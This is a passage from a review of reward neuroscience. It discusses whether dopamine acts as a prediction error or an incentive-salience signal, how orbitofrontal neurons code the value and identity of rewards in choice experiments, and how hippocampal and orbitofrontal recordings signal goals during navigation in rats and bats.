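Blocking D2 receptors affected one response and not the other. Roughley and Killcross tentatively suggest that D1 receptors help animals learn what predicts food, while D2 receptors help make the cue attractive. A defender of the incentive-salience account can argue that rats prone to sign-tracking find the dish attractive when there is no lever to chew. These rats would then be "sign-tracking to the goal", and would need dopamine for the same reason as before. Roughley and Killcross think this argument is weak because it doesn't explain the D2 result.

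Their own argument also leaves open the possibility that both drugs acted on a single process, which sign-tracking depends on more heavily. We would then expect a strong dose to affect both responses, as the D1 drug did, and a weak dose to affect only sign-tracking, as the D2 drug did. The D2 drug did have the weaker effect on both responses while the rats were taking it.

### When a prediction error also drives behaviour

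If dopamine only drives learning, a larger burst at a cue should change what an animal does on later trials, but if it also motivates, the burst should affect behaviour straight away. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) looked for this immediate effect in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* by reanalysing recordings of 14 mice from the odour experiment by Qian and colleagues.

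On the last day of the first training phase, the mice licked more in anticipation of water on trials when the odour produced a larger dopamine response. The average correlation was 0.33, even though the probability that water followed the odour never changed. The correlation remained when Hennig and colleagues left out the second half of each session, so fullness didn't explain it. Data from four other studies showed the same tendency.

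A correlation like this could arise without dopamine causing any licking. If a mouse smells the odour more clearly on some trials, it may both expect more water and produce a larger dopamine response. Hennig and colleagues simulated this and found that it could produce similar, though weaker, correlations.

They therefore examined the gaps between trials, when there was no odour. Dopamine sometimes peaked spontaneously, and the mice licked more in the quarter-second after a peak than in the quarter-second before it. Larger peaks preceded larger increases. The effect appeared during the original training and when some water arrived without a cue, but it vanished in mice whose extra water always followed a second odour.

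This exception shows that a rise in dopamine isn't enough to make a mouse lick. Hennig and colleagues suggest that the mouse's expectation of reward controls whether dopamine has an effect. That makes sense for mice that had learned water comes only after an odour, but it doesn't fully explain the original training, when dopamine peaks preceded licking even though no water came between trials then either.

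An earlier experiment provides better evidence of causation. Researchers inhibited dopamine neurons during the cue on a random half of trials, and the mice licked less on those trials than on the others. A change in learned value would carry over to later trials of both kinds, so it could not produce this difference.

Hennig and colleagues' model uses the ordinary TD error δ twice. The error corrects the animal's value estimates, and it also sets the amount of licking on trial t:

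licking(t) = aδ(t) + (1 − a) × licking(t − 1)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much licking depends on the current trial. The rival model replaces δ with the cue's value, V. The two models make different predictions for the contingency experiment, where unannounced water reduced the error at the odour without changing how much water the odour predicted. Licking fell, as expected if the error drives licking.

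Some researchers still doubt that dopamine's immediate effect is large. Long and Masmanidis, who argue that dopamine is mainly for learning, describe an experiment in which mice moved freely in an open space with no reward. Whenever a mouse made a movement the experimenters had chosen, they stimulated its dopamine fibres at a natural strength. The mouse gradually made that movement more often, and the change outlasted the stimulation. This is good evidence that dopamine drives learning, but it doesn't rule out a smaller immediate effect.

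The two camps are now closer than their labels suggest. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory has defended the TD account, is one of Hennig's co-authors, and in their model dopamine has the immediate influence on behaviour that incentive-salience theorists have long claimed. The model revives McClure and colleagues' idea that one prediction error can both correct values and affect action. Even in the salt experiment, both accounts predict approach if the brain revalues the salt cue as soon as the body needs salt, because the cue then produces a positive prediction error.

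Hennig and colleagues' model and incentive-salience theory still differ when one cue follows another. After training, the second cue produces no prediction error, so in the model it adds no motivation to act. Incentive-salience theory predicts that the second cue will attract the animal most, and the pallidal recordings with amphetamine support this. Hennig and colleagues studied licking for water after an odour. Being drawn to a lever is a different behaviour, and prediction error may explain it less well.

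### Does dopamine teach by surprise or by worth?

Rats will repeatedly press a lever to stimulate their dopamine neurons, so the stimulation may itself be a reward. This makes it harder to interpret experiments that use stimulation to show that dopamine drives learning. The stimulation might imitate a prediction error, or it might make the food seem better, in which case the rat's own brain would produce the error.

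Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, discuss an experiment that separates these possibilities and conclude that dopamine teaches by producing a prediction error. Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, describe such a test in detail. They used Steinberg and colleagues' design, in which a cue (A) that already predicts food normally blocks learning about an added cue (X).

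A first experiment with 15 rats confirmed that stimulating dopamine neurons as the food arrived overcame the blocking. In the second experiment, which used 36 rats, the critical group received stimulation with the food both when A appeared alone and later when X was added. If stimulation makes food better, the rats should have learned to expect the better reward after A, which would have blocked learning about X. If stimulation creates a new prediction error each time, they should still have learned about X.

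They did learn about X. In the final test, the critical group spent almost as much time at the food port during X as during an unblocked control cue, a difference of about 0.4 percentage points. The three comparison groups spent at least 10 points less time there during X. Pairing stimulation with food after the control cue didn't increase responding to that cue either, which is further evidence that the stimulation had not made the food more valuable.

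The argument tacitly assumes that stimulating the neurons with light forces an error that the rat's expectations can't cancel. Suppose instead that food is worth 1 and stimulation adds 0.5 to whatever error the neurons would otherwise signal. Cue A's value will climb to 1.5, where the total error is 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0, and X will be blocked just as if the food had become better. The two accounts would then predict the same result. Direct stimulation may well force an error that can't be cancelled, but Campbell and colleagues found that dopamine dipped in mice when stimulation failed to come, which suggests that they can learn to expect it to some degree.

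Other experiments make it less likely that stimulating dopamine neurons produces learning only because animals value the stimulation. Millard (2022) found that stimulation at the frequencies at which dopamine neurons fire during learning did not support robust self-stimulation, and that animals did not treat it as a meaningful reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports that stimulation helped rats learn links between neutral cues without making those cues valuable. The second result also counts against the standard TD account, because a TD error should have changed the cues' value.

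### What incentive-salience theory still has to explain

Berridge and Robinson concluded in 1998 that dopamine was not needed for learning about rewards. The stimulation experiments don't directly contradict this, because dopamine could be enough to produce learning without being necessary for it. But a theory in which dopamine only makes cues attractive cannot explain why a burst helps a rat connect two neutral cues. If dopamine has both roles, the theory needs to explain when a burst produces learning, when it makes a cue attractive, and when it does both. This could depend on which receptors or target regions the dopamine acts on.

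The direction of dopamine's effect is also disputed. *Dopamine supports reward prediction to constrain reward seeking* (2025) argues that dopamine released in the nucleus accumbens in response to a cue supports predictions that restrain reward seeking. If so, more cue-evoked dopamine won't always mean more "wanting".

Heck and colleagues cite experiments in which rats responded more strongly to a cue that only sometimes led to food than to one that always did. If a cue leads to one pellet half the time, its learned value is 0.5, compared with 1 for a reliable cue. Multiplying both by the same hunger factor κ makes the reliable cue more attractive, which is the opposite of what the rats showed. One proposal is that uncertainty keeps dopamine high by signalling that there is still something to learn. But the prediction errors at the time of the food are +0.5 when it comes and −0.5 when it doesn't,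 so they average to zero unless positive errors count for more than negative ones.

The theory also has to explain how the brain matches each appetite to the right cues, a problem Zhang and colleagues left unsolved. The strength of the "wanting" signal can't explain this matching, because a cue for salt and a cue for sugar may be equally attractive to a rat that needs both.

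## Orbitofrontal cortex: how much a reward is worth and which reward it is

To match an appetite to the right cue, an animal needs to know which reward the cue predicts and how much that reward is worth. Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex contain both kinds of information. Researchers disagree about which kind the region mainly supplies, and some doubt that the brain uses a single scale of value.

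### An exchange rate between two juices

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings of orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys that were choosing between two juices in varying amounts. A monkey that prefers grape juice to apple juice when offered one drop of each will still give up the grape for enough apple. If it chooses each equally often when offered one drop of grape or three of apple, then one drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to this monkey, and we can measure every offer in drops of apple.

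Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, describe three groups of neurons that respond during such choices. An offer-value neuron's firing depends on the value of one particular juice on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it. A chosen-value neuron's firing depends on the value of the juice the monkey takes, whichever juice that is. A chosen-juice neuron's firing depends on which juice the monkey takes, regardless of the amount. The table shows what each group would track in the example.

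| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value, grape | Offer value, apple | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | Grape | 3 | 2 | 3 | Grape |
| 1 grape or 3 apple | Grape | 3 | 3 | 3 | Grape |
| 1 grape or 3 apple | Apple | 3 | 3 | 3 | Apple |
| 1 grape or 5 apple | Apple | 3 | 5 | 5 | Apple |

Suppose a monkey values one drop of grape juice as much as three drops of apple. When it chooses between them, chosen-value neurons should respond identically whichever it takes, while chosen-juice neurons should respond differently depending on the juice. This suggests that chosen-value neurons represent a common currency and chosen-juice neurons represent a target. The corridor with equal rewards at both ends is the same kind of test.

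Orbitofrontal neurons in monkeys respond to the juices regardless of their position, so chosen-juice activity isn't just a plan to look left or right. But the activity might only reflect a decision that another region has made, or the expectation of a taste. It would count as a goal representation only if changing it experimentally made the monkey switch to the other juice.

Other recordings support both kinds of coding but don't always distinguish between them. *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* reports that 65% of neurons in one monkey and 54% in another responded differently to different juices. Some of these neurons may have been responding to value, since monkeys like some juices more than others. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* reports that as monkeys kept drinking a mixture of blackcurrant and grape juice, they became less willing to give up blackcurrant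 juice for grape, and the neurons' responses shifted to match.

### Stimulating the region during a choice

Electrical stimulation provides evidence that monkeys use these values. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that relatively low currents raised the value of individual offers and predictably biased monkeys' choices. A high current made their choices more erratic, but it could also have affected nerve fibres running to other regions.

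Ballesta and colleagues therefore tried currents of 5 to 15 microamps, much weaker than the 25 to 125 used in the earlier experiments. Two monkeys saw two offers in sequence, then chose one with an eye movement. The researchers applied the current in half of the trials that involved a real choice, during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42.

To analyse the choices, Ballesta and colleagues fitted a curve to each session. Leaving out a term for the order of the offers, the probability that the monkey chooses juice B over its preferred juice A is

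P(choose B) = Φ(η log(q_B / (ρ q_A)))

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer, and ρ is the exchange rate, which was 3 in the grape and apple example. The steepness η measures how consistent the choices are. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 0.5.

A lower η makes a monkey's choices less consistent without changing what the juices are worth to it. If ρ is 3 and η is 4, a monkey offered one drop of grape juice or two of apple takes the apple 5% of the time. If η falls to 2, it takes the apple 21% of the time. When the offer is three drops of apple, it takes the apple 50% of the time at either value of η.

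Stimulation during the second offer lowered η but didn't systematically change ρ or the monkeys' preference for the first or second offer. Stimulation during the first offer didn't lower η. Since the monkeys could compare the offers only once they had seen both, Ballesta and colleagues concluded that the current disrupted the comparison and left the values intact. The monkeys didn't make more errors, respond more slowly or fall back on habits such as repeating their last choice.

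The current might instead have disturbed the monkeys' memory of the first offer while they looked at the second. The orbitofrontal cortex would still contribute to the choice, though perhaps by holding a value in memory. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) provides some support for the comparison account. It reports many orbitofrontal neurons that encoded the difference in value between two options when the second one appeared.

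### Damage and devaluation

An animal can choose between familiar juices by comparing one number for each. After devaluation, it also has to know which cue leads to the food it no longer wants. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* cites four monkey studies, published between 2004 and 2013, in which a normal response to devaluation required the orbitofrontal cortex. In the typical result, described by Barack (2025) in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, monkeys with damage to the central part of the region learn which objects lead to which foods as well as healthy monkeys do. But after eating their fill of a favourite food, they tend to keep choosing the objects that lead to it.

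*Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* describes an experiment that used a drug to temporarily quiet two brain areas in five monkeys. One area was about 5 millimetres in front of the other. The monkeys received the drug either before or after a meal that made one food less valuable to them. Barack reports that quieting the rear area impaired later choices only if it happened before the meal, while quieting the front area impaired them only if it happened afterwards. The rear area therefore seems to help update a food's value, and the front area seems to help apply the new value to a choice.

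In rats, the orbitofrontal cortex appears to matter more for cues than for actions. *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex* (Panayi and Killcross, 2018) found that damage to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the effect of devaluation on responses to Pavlovian cues but not on instrumental actions. Rats must therefore be able to use other parts of the brain to connect an action with its outcome.

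A failed devaluation test doesn't show whether the animal has lost track of the reward's identity or its value. In 2011, McDannald and colleagues separated the two in rats with a version of the blocking experiment, changing either the amount of food or its flavour when they added the second cue. Healthy rats learned about the added cue in both cases. Rats with orbitofrontal damage learned about it only when the amount changed. Because the two flavours of food had the same value, this is stronger evidence than a failed devaluation test that the orbitofrontal cortex helps track a reward's identity.

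### Identity in the human brain

Researchers can temporarily disrupt the region in people with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies magnetic pulses through the skull. Howard and colleagues used it to show that people need a network centred on the posterior orbitofrontal cortex to respond normally to devaluation. Liu, Porter and colleagues (2025) replicated that result in *Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior* and asked whether the anterior part does something different.

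The 48 participants learned to choose pictures that led to sweet or savoury food odours over pictures that led to clean air. Any odour counted as a correct choice, so participants did not need to learn which picture led to which odour. The next day they chose between pictures for sweet and savoury odours, ate a meal that matched one of the odours, and chose again without receiving any odours. Everyone completed this two-day procedure three times, with new pictures each time. They received real stimulation before learning in one round and before the meal in another. In the remaining round they received only sham stimulation.

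The target was the anterior region in 23 people and the posterior region in 25. The pulses went to a spot on the side of the prefrontal cortex that was strongly connected to the target. Posterior stimulation before the meal made people choose the odour of the food they had just eaten their fill of more often than sham stimulation did. Anterior stimulation before the meal had no detectable effect. People in every condition rated that food's odour as less pleasant after the meal, so the stimulation hadn't stopped them from going off the food.

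Anterior stimulation before learning also impaired choices after the meal the next day, while posterior stimulation before learning had no significant effect. Liu and colleagues concluded that the anterior region helps people learn which reward each picture predicts and the posterior region helps them use that knowledge. The evidence is better for the posterior region's role, because the two groups differed significantly in their response to stimulation before the meal (p = 0.006) but not before learning (p = 0.37). However, the effects of this kind of stimulation last about 50 minutes, long enough to affect both the 15-minute meal and the choices after it. Posterior stimulation may therefore have prevented people from updating the reward's value, as in the monkeys, rather than from using what they had learned.

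Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, looked for activity that predicts which reward a person will pursue. They scanned 30 hungry people and gave each person two food odours they found about equally pleasant, such as orange and popcorn. Participants learned that two symbols predicted one odour and two predicted the other. They also learned which odour they could collect on each of six cartoon planets.

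In the test, people saw two symbols before choosing between planets. When both symbols predicted the same odour, people tended to choose a planet that offered it. Activity in the left lateral orbitofrontal cortex resembled the pattern that symbols for that odour had produced during learning. Witkowski and colleagues found this resemblance even when they compared different symbols for the same odour, so the region was not just responding to a symbol's appearance. Differences in how pleasant the odours were did not explain the result either.

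When the symbols predicted different odours, people chose the two about equally often (46.7% for the first). They tended to choose the odour whose pattern had been stronger beforehand. This is what a goal signal should look like, because the choice varied while the rewards stayed roughly equal in value. But the result was fragile. It was significant in the original analysis (p = 0.009) and fell just short of significance when Witkowski and colleagues selected the relevant part of the region more strictly (p = 0.054).

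On trials with high activity in the nucleus accumbens, but not on trials with low activity, the more strongly the orbitofrontal cortex represented an expected odour, the more strongly another frontal area, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, represented the corresponding button press. Witkowski and colleagues suggest that the accumbens, which is also involved in "wanting", amplifies the effect of an expected reward on action. The evidence is correlational, so the expectation and the action could both depend on something else, such as attention to one of the symbols.

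### Rats and mice give opposite answers

Silencing parts of the orbitofrontal cortex has left choices between foods intact, which is not what we would expect if the region compares values. In *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice* (2017), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues used light to silence the lateral part in rats. The rats responded abnormally after devaluation but traded off different foods as usual. Gardner and colleagues then silenced the medial part in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), and these choices were again unaffected. The silencing had evidently worked, because it disrupted another task that depends on the medial part.

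Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found the opposite. Their mice chose between water and sugar water by licking one of two spouts. The odour on each side indicated which drink the mouse would get there, and the odour's concentration indicated how much. Across 19 mice, one unit of the preferred drink was worth an average of 2.39 units of the other.

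Silencing the lateral area with light in seven mice made their choices much less consistent and shifted the exchange rate unpredictably from session to session. The same light had no effect in three mice without the light-sensitive protein. Because the area lies near the olfactory bulb, Kuwabara and colleagues confined the protein to the lateral area in five of the seven mice, and the effect remained. Two other mice learned a version in which weaker odours meant larger drinks, and they chose much as the others did, so faint smells were not simply confusing the animals. The lateral area may still help mice interpret odours, which rats or monkeys choosing by sight would not need to do.

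A difference between species can't explain the conflict, because *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that inhibiting the orbitofrontal cortex did impair economic choice in rats. Gardner and colleagues have since proposed that the region matters when an animal has to form or revise its preferences. In *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2019), they found that silencing it disrupted rats' choices after a food's value changed. In *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference* (2020), they concluded that rats need the lateral part to establish or modify the knowledge behind a choice, but not to make an established choice.

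This fits the devaluation results well. It is harder to reconcile with the results from the mice, which had already learned the task, or from the rats in the contrary study, which had reached a set standard of performance before the inhibition. Those animals may have been calculating values anew on each trial while Gardner and colleagues' rats relied on stored preferences, but the animals' choices alone don't show this.

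### A store of values or a map of the task

According to the value theory, which Padoa-Schioppa defends, the orbitofrontal cortex represents what each option is worth so that the animal can choose. The juice neurons, the stimulation experiments and the results in mice all support this. But monkeys with orbitofrontal damage can still learn and remember which objects bring rewards, which is a difficulty for the theory. According to Barack, Padoa-Schioppa replies that animals use different values for choosing and for learning. That answers the findings about learning, but not Gardner and colleagues' first experiments, because the rats in those were making economic choices.

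Another theory is that the region represents a map of the task, meaning the situations an animal can be in and what leads from one to another. Barack illustrates such a map with a person waiting to cross a street. Crossing now might carry a 0.6 chance of reaching the other side and a 0.4 chance of ending up in hospital, while waiting leaves the person where they are. This structure isn't itself a value, though the value of each action depends on it.

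The map theory explains why orbitofrontal damage matters most when an animal has to use what it knows in a new way, as after devaluation, and why some orbitofrontal neurons encode the current rule of a task. In a brain-imaging study by Schuck and colleagues, people judged overlapping pictures of faces and houses, and had to remember earlier trials to know which to judge. Only the medial orbitofrontal cortex encoded all three hidden facts they needed.

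However, Baxter and colleagues tested monkeys on a task that required choosing one type of picture four times in a row and then switching to another. No cue indicated their place in the sequence, yet monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage performed as well as healthy ones, so they could evidently track a hidden state without the region. Defenders of the theory can reply that other areas also hold the map and that the orbitofrontal cortex adds values to it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory much more like its rival.

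Elston and Wallis (2025), in *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, tested both theories by making a picture's value depend on the situation. A cue showed two monkeys whether state A or state B applied. In state A, a lollipop picture earned four drops of apple juice and a postbox picture earned one. In state B, the amounts were reversed. The monkeys chose the better picture on at least 93% of trials in both states.

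Neurons in the hippocampus encoded the state when the cue appeared, while orbitofrontal neurons mostly encoded it later, when the monkeys had to choose. Many orbitofrontal neurons also tracked value in only one of the two states. Elston and Wallis treated the activity of the whole population as a point in a space, which moved along a line as value rose. The lines for the two states were 77° apart in the orbitofrontal cortex but only 34° apart in the hippocampus. A decoder that measured value along the line for state A would pick up about 22% of the movement along the line for state B in the orbitofrontal cortex (the cosine of 77°), compared with 83% in the hippocampus.

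Elston and Wallis argue that this counts against a common currency, because a single scale should work in both states. They also argue against a strict map theory, because the hippocampus encoded the state first. The second argument is convincing for this task, but the first is limited because every reward was apple juice, and a common currency is meant to compare different goods. Earlier studies that varied the pairs of juices on offer found the same value code from one pair to the next. The monkeys might have a common scale for different juices within each state, even if the neurons that encode it change between states.

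### Does the brain need a common currency?

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue more radically that animals and people can often choose without calculating the value of their options. Some learning algorithms adjust the probability of each action directly, raising it after good results and lowering it after bad ones. In rock, paper, scissors, such a learner may end up playing each move a third of the time, but this probability is not the move's value. People also use rules of thumb, such as comparing two products on the most important feature and ignoring the rest if the difference is big enough.

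Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that these methods still use value at some point. To calculate how much to change each probability, the learning algorithm needs a total reward that combines, for example, food and safety on one scale. People also learn which rule of thumb is worth using in which situation, and Sripada cites evidence that they do so by weighing each rule's accuracy against the time it takes. If two brain systems recommend different actions in incompatible formats, the brain could still compare how valuable following each system has been.

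Sripada also argues that choice without a common scale would be impractical. With ten goods, a brain would need to store 45 exchange rates, one for each pair, but only ten values on a common scale. In brain imaging, activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the value of many kinds of goods, including food, money and attractive faces. But separate groups of neurons for food and money could produce the same imaging results.

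Sripada makes a good case that a learner needs to put different rewards on one scale, but his reply concedes much of what Hayden and Niv say about the moment of choice. An agent might use value only to train its actor, and then act without consulting value. Chosen-value neurons would fit this, since they encode the value of an option the animal has already selected and could supply the expectation for a prediction error. Offer-value neurons are harder for Hayden and Niv to explain, because stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex changed what offers were worth to the monkeys and biased their choices accordingly. Monkeys seem to use values when they choose, at least in that task.

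The common scale might also lie partly outside the orbitofrontal cortex. Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, scanned 20 people who chose between sounds and coloured patterns that earned money. Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex depended on whether the option was a sound or a pattern, while those in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not. The sense-specific signals disappeared when people followed instructions instead of choosing by value. Because the reward was always money, the experiment shows a common scale for different kinds of cue rather than different kinds of reward.

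### Identity and value in one population

A population of neurons can represent identity and value together. In the simple case of offer-value neurons, which neurons are active can indicate the juice, and their firing rate indicates its value. Barack also cites recordings by Kimmel and colleagues in which values, choices and expected outcomes lay along separate directions in population activity. These variables can therefore be distinguished in the population's activity even when a single neuron responds to several of them.

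Suppose one neuron fires at a rate of v + j and another at v − j, where v is the reward's value and j is 1 for grape juice and −1 for apple juice. The two rates are 4 and 2 for grape juice worth 3, 2 and 4 for apple juice worth 3, and 6 and 4 for grape juice worth 5. The average of the two rates gives the value, and half the difference between them identifies the juice. Neither neuron is enough by itself, since the first fires at 4 both for grape juice worth 3 and for apple juice worth 5.

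Changing the two rates would test more directly what the activity does. If the brain uses such a code, raising both rates by 1 should make an animal value the same juice more, while swapping them should make it expect the other juice and perhaps pursue it. An electrode that excites all the neurons around it can't make the swap. An experimenter would need to control the two kinds of neuron separately and find the right directions again for each task state, because Elston and Wallis found that the direction for value can change with the state.

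## Recordings of goal location during navigation

When a monkey chooses between grape and apple juice, the rewards differ in taste and often in value. Navigation experiments can avoid both differences by offering the same water at several destinations. Neurons that distinguish between these destinations can't be responding to the kind of reward or, if the journeys are equally long, to its value.

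Much of this research concerns the place cells of the hippocampus, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular area, called its place field. Together the fields cover the whole environment, so researchers can decode a rat's location from which cells are firing. But to travel to a place it can't see, a rat also has to keep track of where that place is.

### What would count as a destination signal

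Suppose a rat at the third of ten water wells in a row is about to run to the eighth. Neural activity that reflected only its position would be the same whichever well it was about to visit. Activity that reflected the route would change if the rat ran to well 8 from the other side, and activity that reflected expected reward would change if well 8 gave more water.

A signal for the destination should differ between runs to well 8 and runs to well 5, but stay the same for every route to well 8 and any amount of water there. When the rat is about to go to the wrong well, the signal should indicate that well.

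### Ten wells in a row

Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, used a maze of this kind, two metres long and almost dark. Only two of the ten wells gave water at any time, and the rats had to run back and forth between them. A rat had to lick at the correct well for one to two seconds before any water came. After at least six correct choices in a row, the water switched to a new pair of wells. Lights under all ten wells signalled the change, so they did not reveal the new locations.

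Basu and colleagues recorded 2,927 orbitofrontal neurons in four rats. About 81% of the neurons fired differently at different places on the maze, but most of these neurons' firing patterns also depended on how far the rat was into its journey. The neurons distinguished between wells much better when the rat stopped to lick than when it ran past.

A decoder trained on neural activity around departure and arrival could identify the rat's next destination. It indicated the well where the rat was standing, then switched abruptly to the destination, on average 1.1 seconds before the rat moved, and continued to indicate it for the whole journey. The wells in between did not appear one after another, as they would if the activity were tracing out the route.

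The decoder might have been picking up the direction in which the rat was about to run. To test this, Basu and colleagues shuffled the destination labels separately for runs in each of the two directions, then trained a new decoder. This decoder could still use direction to predict the destination, but it did worse than the original. The original also outperformed decoders that could use only speed, acceleration or the length of the journey.

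Value is a poor explanation here, although the juice experiments showed that orbitofrontal neurons also encode it. A run from well 3 to well 8 is as long as the reverse run and earns the same amount of water, so the two should have the same value.

### Why the errors matter

On a correct run, the rat is heading for the well where it ought to go, so the neural activity might reflect the correct well and not the rat's own target. The decoder could also work out the destination without a signal for it, by combining the rat's position with some trace of which two wells were in use. If wells 3 and 8 were in use and the rat was at well 3, the next stop had to be well 8. Slow drift in the recordings could provide that trace, because the decoder was trained on other trials from the same block.

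Errors distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the rat at well 3 mistakenly sets off for well 6, which gave water in the previous block. Its target is then well 6, but the correct choice, which follows from its position and the current pair of wells, is still well 8.

Basu and colleagues trained their decoder only on correct trials, then applied it to activity at the start of error trials. It identified the wrong well the rat went on to visit as accurately as it identified the right well on correct trials. This is the best evidence that the signal follows the animal's target.

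A general error signal could not produce this result. Gonzalez and Giocomo (2024), in *Parahippocampal neurons encode task-relevant information for goal-directed navigation*, found that many neurons in regions next to the hippocampus fired more after rats took the wrong branch of a maze. Such activity might show that a rat was going wrong, but it would not identify one wrong well among several.

A rat that runs to well 6 presumably expects water there, so the signal might represent where the rat thinks the next water is rather than where it has decided to go. To separate the two, an experimenter would need a rat that knew of water in two places and was free to choose either.

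### Disturbing the signal at departure

Orbitofrontal activity at departure seems to determine much of the activity that follows. Basu and colleagues fitted a simple model of how this activity changes during a run, gave it only the activity at departure, and ran it forward for 2.5 seconds. The simulated activity indicated the destination more clearly over time. On error trials, it came to indicate the wrong well.

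The researchers then disturbed the real activity in three rats, using optogenetics to make orbitofrontal neurons fire in response to laser pulses. The rats began to make more errors as soon as a 40-second series of pulses started. A six-second series caused more errors on the next run if it began when the rat set off than when the rat started licking. The rats had largely recovered by the run after that, so they had not simply forgotten where the water was.

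The orbitofrontal cortex therefore helps determine where the rat goes, especially while the destination signal is developing. But the pulses excited neurons indiscriminately, and Basu and colleagues could not choose which wrong well a rat would visit. A more complete test of a goal representation would be to impose the activity pattern for well 6 and check whether the rat ran there.

### Firing that points towards the goal

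Some place cells carry information about the direction of a goal. In *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, Ormond and O'Keefe (2022) recorded place cells in rats on a maze of platforms that rise and fall. A rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring platforms rise, then steps onto one of them, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. While it waits, it looks all around, so the experimenters can measure how each cell fires at every heading. Earlier studies could rarely do this because the animals usually moved towards the goal whenever possible.

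In five rats, 142 of 456 place cells fired according to the rat's heading relative to a particular point. A typical cell might fire most when the rat faced that point, wherever the rat stood in the place field. If we draw the cell's preferred headings as arrows on a map, they converge on the point, which Ormond and O'Keefe call a convergence sink. The sinks were scattered over the maze and beyond it, but in four of the five rats they were densest around the goal. Averaged over all these cells, the arrows converged close to the goal.

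When the experimenters moved the goal, four rats learned the new location within a session, and their sinks became concentrated around it. This mostly happened because some cells lost their sinks and others gained them. Only 28 cells had a sink both before and after the move, and in 64% of these the sink moved towards the new goal.

As a group, the cells fire less the further the rat turns away from the goal, so the rat could use their activity to choose between platforms when neither leads straight to the goal. If one platform lies 30° from the goal direction and the other 90°, the cells will fire more when the rat faces the 30° platform.

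However, value could explain the same pattern. Stepping 30° off course is better than stepping 90° off course, so activity that tracked the value of each heading would also peak towards the goal, and the peak would shift when the goal moved. Because the rats had only one goal at a time, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Before a wrong choice, the cells fired less when the rat faced the goal, and the direction of strongest firing rotated away from it, even before the rat could see which platforms it would be offered. This links the cells to the rat's choice, but the errors are less informative than those in the ten-well maze because the result doesn't identify some other place that the rat was aiming for.

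In 2017, Sarel and colleagues reported similar cells in bats. These neurons, in CA1, an output region of the hippocampus, responded to the direction and distance of a goal as the bats flew towards it. Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, note that the distance cells fired in a reliable order during the approach, whatever the angle, and that most direction cells were specific to one goal. Such direction cells carry some information about which goal it is.

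*Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation* reports that this activity faded over 10 to 15 minutes after the goal moved. This slow fading suggests a memory of the old goal more than a signal for the bat's current target, unless the bats kept flying to the old location. The bats also spent most of their time flying towards the goal, so Ormond and O'Keefe's concern about other headings applies to these recordings too.

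### Which set of goals is in use

Hiroshi Ito's laboratory, which ran the ten-well experiment, later used the same kind of maze to study how the hippocampus distinguishes between sets of goals. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026), Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues trained rats to visit three wells in order, one at each end and one in the middle. The middle well changed in the second block of trials and changed back in the third.

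Recordings of 1,861 CA1 neurons in nine rats showed that the map of the maze stayed much the same across blocks. A decoder located the rat with an average error of 12.7 centimetres when trained within a single block and 12.6 centimetres when trained across all the blocks. But about 40% of the place cells whose fields stayed in the same place fired at a different rate when the middle goal changed.

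Much as Elston and Wallis did with value, Golipour and colleagues looked for the directions in which population activity moved when the rat's position or the block changed. Two directions for position explained 40.1% of the variance in activity, and one direction for the block explained 4.9%. The block direction was nearly at right angles to the position directions, so a change of goals could shift the activity without disrupting a decoder's estimate of position. The block signal's smaller share of the variance doesn't make it unimportant, because variance measures how much activity changes, not how the rest of the brain uses it.

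In the third block, the activity largely returned to its original pattern. Along the block direction, the first and second blocks were 3.73 units apart, while the first and third were 1.91 units apart. The 1.91-unit gap was not significantly larger than the largest gap between trials within a single block. If the activity had only drifted with time, the third block should have been further from the first than the second was.

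Golipour and colleagues call this signal a goal state, meaning the set of rewarded wells and not the next well the rat will visit. They also found it in the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. The block direction explained 7.2% of the variance in the prefrontal recordings and 19.6% in the nucleus reuniens. But a decoder could not predict the rat's next well from activity in either region as the rat set off. A brain region can evidently carry information about which goals are available without indicating which one the animal is pursuing.

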